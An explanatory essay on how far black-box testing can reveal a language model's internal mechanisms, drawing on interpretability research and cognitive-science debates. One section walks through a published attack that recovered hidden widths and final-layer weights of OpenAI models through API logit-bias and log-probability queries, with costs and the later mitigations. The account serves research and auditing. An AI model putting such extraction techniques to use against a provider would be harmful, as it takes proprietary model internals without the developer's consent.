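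*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is largely about what counts as intelligence, which a claim about mechanism doesn't depend on. Block's example is hard to avoid for such a claim, because a person and a lookup table could hold equally good conversations, so the conversation alone doesn't reveal the process that produced it.

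### Different weights, same answers

Neural networks have a trivial form of this equivalence. If two units in a hidden layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, the order of the weights changes but every output stays the same. The units in a layer of 1,024 can be ordered in about 10^2,640 ways. This does not affect claims about a "rabbit" feature, because the feature does the same job wherever it sits in the layer.

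Networks can also learn the same task by different methods. One example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier research found small networks that do this by adding angles, a method called the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that structurally similar networks tend to use a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and so do 11 and 3. The midpoint of the first pair lies towards 7 and the midpoint of the second lies towards 1, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line joining 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the line. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch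 it sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

If both kinds of network answer every sum correctly, a tester can't tell them apart by their answers but might be able to by their confidence. The distance from the centre of the clock to the midpoint is |cos(θ/2)| of the radius, where θ is the angle between the numbers. This gives 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 11 and 3, and zero for 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre and so lies on every line. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about some pairs than about others with the same sum, though using several circles at once can reduce the effect. A Clock network has no such reason to vary, so a tester with access to log-probabilities could look for this variation.

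Whether the methods differ also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines a Pizza network from the earlier study and finds that it, like a Clock network, uses an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Both networks can therefore be correctly described as combining remainders, even though only one uses the Clock algorithm.

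### Several explanations with full access

Anderson thought the imagery debate would end if someone could open the brain and see whether it operates on pictures or propositions. Researchers who have a model's weights can do something similar, but they may still find more than one explanation for what they see.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The explanation was never unique. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The team also tested whether an algorithm's steps match the network's internal causes and effects. Several algorithms passed this test for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

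An invented network shows how two circuits can both be correct. Its task is to report whether exactly one of two switches is on.

- One pair of units detects "at least one switch on" and "both switches on", and the output subtracts the second from the first.
- Another pair detects "only the left switch on" and "only the right switch on", and the output adds them.

If the network outputs "yes" whenever the total is above zero, either pair is enough to get every case right. A researcher looking for the smallest sufficient circuit would find two. Disabling only one pair would change no answers, which could suggest that neither pair matters.

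Large models can have similar redundancy, as Gemma3 27B does between the newline and the last word of the first line. Some doubt about Claude's mechanism would therefore remain even if Anthropic released the weights.

But that doubt would be much smaller than an API user's. An explanation of the Dallas answer has to account for the swap from Texas to California, and many explanations that fit the plain answer "Austin" cannot. Méloux and colleagues' networks also computed only simple functions. A model that handles all kinds of text gives researchers far more inputs on which explanations could differ, but it also has far more parts from which to build alternatives. It is unclear which effect is larger. One response, which Méloux and colleagues also mention, is to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

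### What narrows the field

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He denied that rival theories must have states that translate into each other. He also denied that propositional theories deserve equal credit just because they can account for results that favoured images.

The second objection seems right as far as the evidence goes. A theory that predicted a result deserves more credit than one whose supporters adjusted it afterwards. But Anderson replied, fairly, that the credit belongs to the representation and the processes together. The claim that the mind stores pictures predicts very little until someone specifies what the mind does with them.

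Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of mental pictures, argued that psychologists can learn about a mental process from more than which responses follow which stimuli. They can also use how long a task takes, what errors people make and when performance breaks down. Using timing to study mental processes is called mental chronometry.

In experiments that Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues published in 1978, people memorised a map and then took longer to scan their mental image of it between places that were farther apart. *Theories of Mental Representation*, a textbook chapter, presents these experiments as a test between the two theories. Pylyshyn instead suggested that people know that scanning a real map takes time and reproduce that delay. Later experiments added physiological evidence. Kosslyn (1994) describes one in which imagining large and small objects activated different places in the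 brain, with behavioural measurements to check that people were really using imagery.

Timing is less useful for studying a language model's immediate answers, because a standard transformer sends easy and hard tokens through the same layers and takes about the same time on both. Testers have to rely on errors instead, such as misjudged line breaks after the characters @@.

The fixed number of layers restricts the rival explanations, though. Anderson's rival theory can match the speed of the original only if its translations take no extra time. In a transformer, those translations would use some of the limited serial depth, so a roundabout mechanism may not fit.

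Large language models are too small to work like Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token prompts, a thousand times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices at each of 20 positions would give 10^20 prompts. A model that answers new questions of this length must use a method that needs less storage than looking up the whole prompt.

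This calculation does not rule out small lookup tables. A large model could easily memorise every two-digit sum and every US state capital. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that memorisation and table lookup do not explain everything these models do, but it claims only that representations drive some of their behaviour. Memorisation therefore remains a serious rival explanation for a model's answers to familiar questions.

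### Recovering the hidden width

An API can also reveal some internal facts almost exactly. The clearest example is the hidden width, the number of values a model uses to represent each token position between layers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered it for five OpenAI models.

A model's last layer turns a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers, into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

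z = W h

The matrix W has one row for each token and d columns. The scores z, called logits, then become probabilities. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

Take a toy model with five output tokens and d = 2, whose last layer computes these scores from the hidden values h₁ and h₂:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A = h₁ | B = h₂ | C = h₁ + h₂ | D = h₁ − h₂ | E = 2h₁ + h₂ |
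| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A tester sees only the five scores in each row. The third row is exactly twice the second minus the first, and every further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows. The hidden width is therefore 2, since unrestricted scores could produce up to five independent rows and these produce only two.

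With real models, rounding prevents the rows from matching exactly. The researchers therefore collected more score vectors than the expected width and measured how much the vectors varied in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply once the number of directions exceeds the true width. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, but the team found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

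No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The team used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside the most likely token, then subtracted the bias from the results. Turning scores into log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the differences between tokens' scores stay the same. By repeating the procedure for the rest of the vocabulary, the team could reconstruct all the scores for a prompt.

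| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

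The team determined the last layer itself less fully than its width, since it could recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. In the toy model, the hidden values could instead be g₁ = h₁ + h₂ and g₂ = h₂, and the last layer would produce the same scores by computing A as g₁ − g₂ and C as g₁. The width is the same in both versions, but the individual hidden values have different meanings. For example, token C depends on two hidden values in the first version and on one in the second. No list of scores can show which version is real.

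*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports the same weakness and suggests using it for audits, because the pattern of possible scores acts as a signature of the model and can reveal some kinds of update. Full scores could have helped distinguish the steering in Golden Gate Claude from fine-tuning of the last layer, since fine-tuning that layer would change the signature and clamping a feature halfway through the model does not. A hidden instruction would also leave the signature unchanged, so this test could not have separated steering from prompting.

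OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much when a customer can't combine biases with log-probabilities, and many current APIs don't offer log-probabilities. A developer could also fake the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding random values to the hidden vector and small extra weights to the last layer, which had no material effect on its predictions.

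### Recovering whole networks

With small enough networks, outsiders can go much further. Many simple networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Consider an invented network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 3)

The network's output is flat up to x = 1, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 3, and then rises with a slope of 3. Someone who can only choose x and read the output will find the two bends, and so learn that there are two hidden units and where each switches on. The second unit adds 2 to the slope, and this factor of 2 could be in its incoming or outgoing weight without changing the function.

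According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers showed in 2019 that they could copy a two-layer ReLU network almost exactly if they knew how its output responded to tiny changes in the input. Later teams estimated those responses from ordinary queries and extended the method to deeper networks. These results don't contradict Moore, because they assume that the attacker knows what kind of network the model is. Moore's positive result also relies on an assumption, a limit on the number of states.

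The methods also need continuous inputs and precise outputs. A language model takes discrete tokens, and its API rounds the outputs. The model also has attention layers and other components that the methods can't handle, and it is much larger than any network they have recovered. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend even their own attack beyond the last layer.

### From width to features

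Outside tests can establish hidden width and tokenisation more firmly than any other internal facts. The width directly limits the possible scores, and the grouping of digits into tokens made the models' addition errors follow a three-digit cycle. Both inferences could be confirmed, either by the developer or from a published tokeniser.

Input-output behaviour can also show that a model uses certain information. If changing only the rhyme of a first line changes the opening of the second, the model must have kept some information about the rhyme. No rival that discards this information can produce the same replies, which is an example of Anderson's condition. If the opening doesn't change, the evidence is weaker, because the model may use the information only on prompts the tester hasn't tried.

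Output scores can also reveal information that has little to do with the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used a model's highest output scores to predict attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. The predictions did better than chance on many attributes with only the 20 highest scores, in some cases after as few as 100 examples. This shows that the information reached the output, but not that the model needed it to answer the question.

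The order of steps is harder to establish. A model asked for the French opposite of "small" could find "large" and translate it, or translate "small" and find the opposite in French. Both methods give "grand". An ambiguous word might distinguish them. Suppose that, in separate questions, the model translates "light" as "léger", meaning not heavy, and gives "dark" as its opposite in English. If it then gives "lourd" ("heavy") as the French opposite of "light", it probably translated first. "Sombre" ("dark") would suggest that it found the opposite first. But a model that handles both operations at once could give either answer. Knowing what a model represents would not settle the order either. Yetman quotes the vision scientist David Marr's remark that several algorithms can often carry out the same process on the same representation.

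Behaviour provides least evidence about the identity and location of features. A model can write a line that leads to its rhyme without storing the rhyme word, as the chain-rule argument about couplets showed. In the toy model, even the complete output scores do not determine what an individual hidden value stands for. Under Yetman's criteria, an internal state is a representation only if it carries information that the system can use, using that information enables robust behaviour, and the state itself plays a causal role. An outsider can check that the behaviour is robust and infer that some state meets the other conditions, but cannot tell which state does.

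The table gives rough likelihood ratios, based on judgement, for the best result that a well-designed outside test could realistically produce:

| Internal fact | Example | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width and tokenisation | The model's hidden width is 2,048 | 100, if the API returns enough scores | 99% |
| Information used | The rhyme affects the start of the next line | 10 | 94% |
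| Order of steps | The model finds Texas before Austin | 3 | 82% |
| Identity and location of features | A "rabbit" feature is active at the newline | 1.5 | 69% |

More testing from the outside can't raise confidence in the "rabbit" claim much. Suppose a reader gives the claim 60%, other explanations that predict exactly the same replies to every prompt 25%, and explanations that predict different replies 15%. Even if testing ruled out every explanation in the last group, confidence in the claim would rise only to 0.60/0.85, or about 71%. To be more confident, the reader would need measurements from inside the model or a reason to find the equivalent explanations less plausible.
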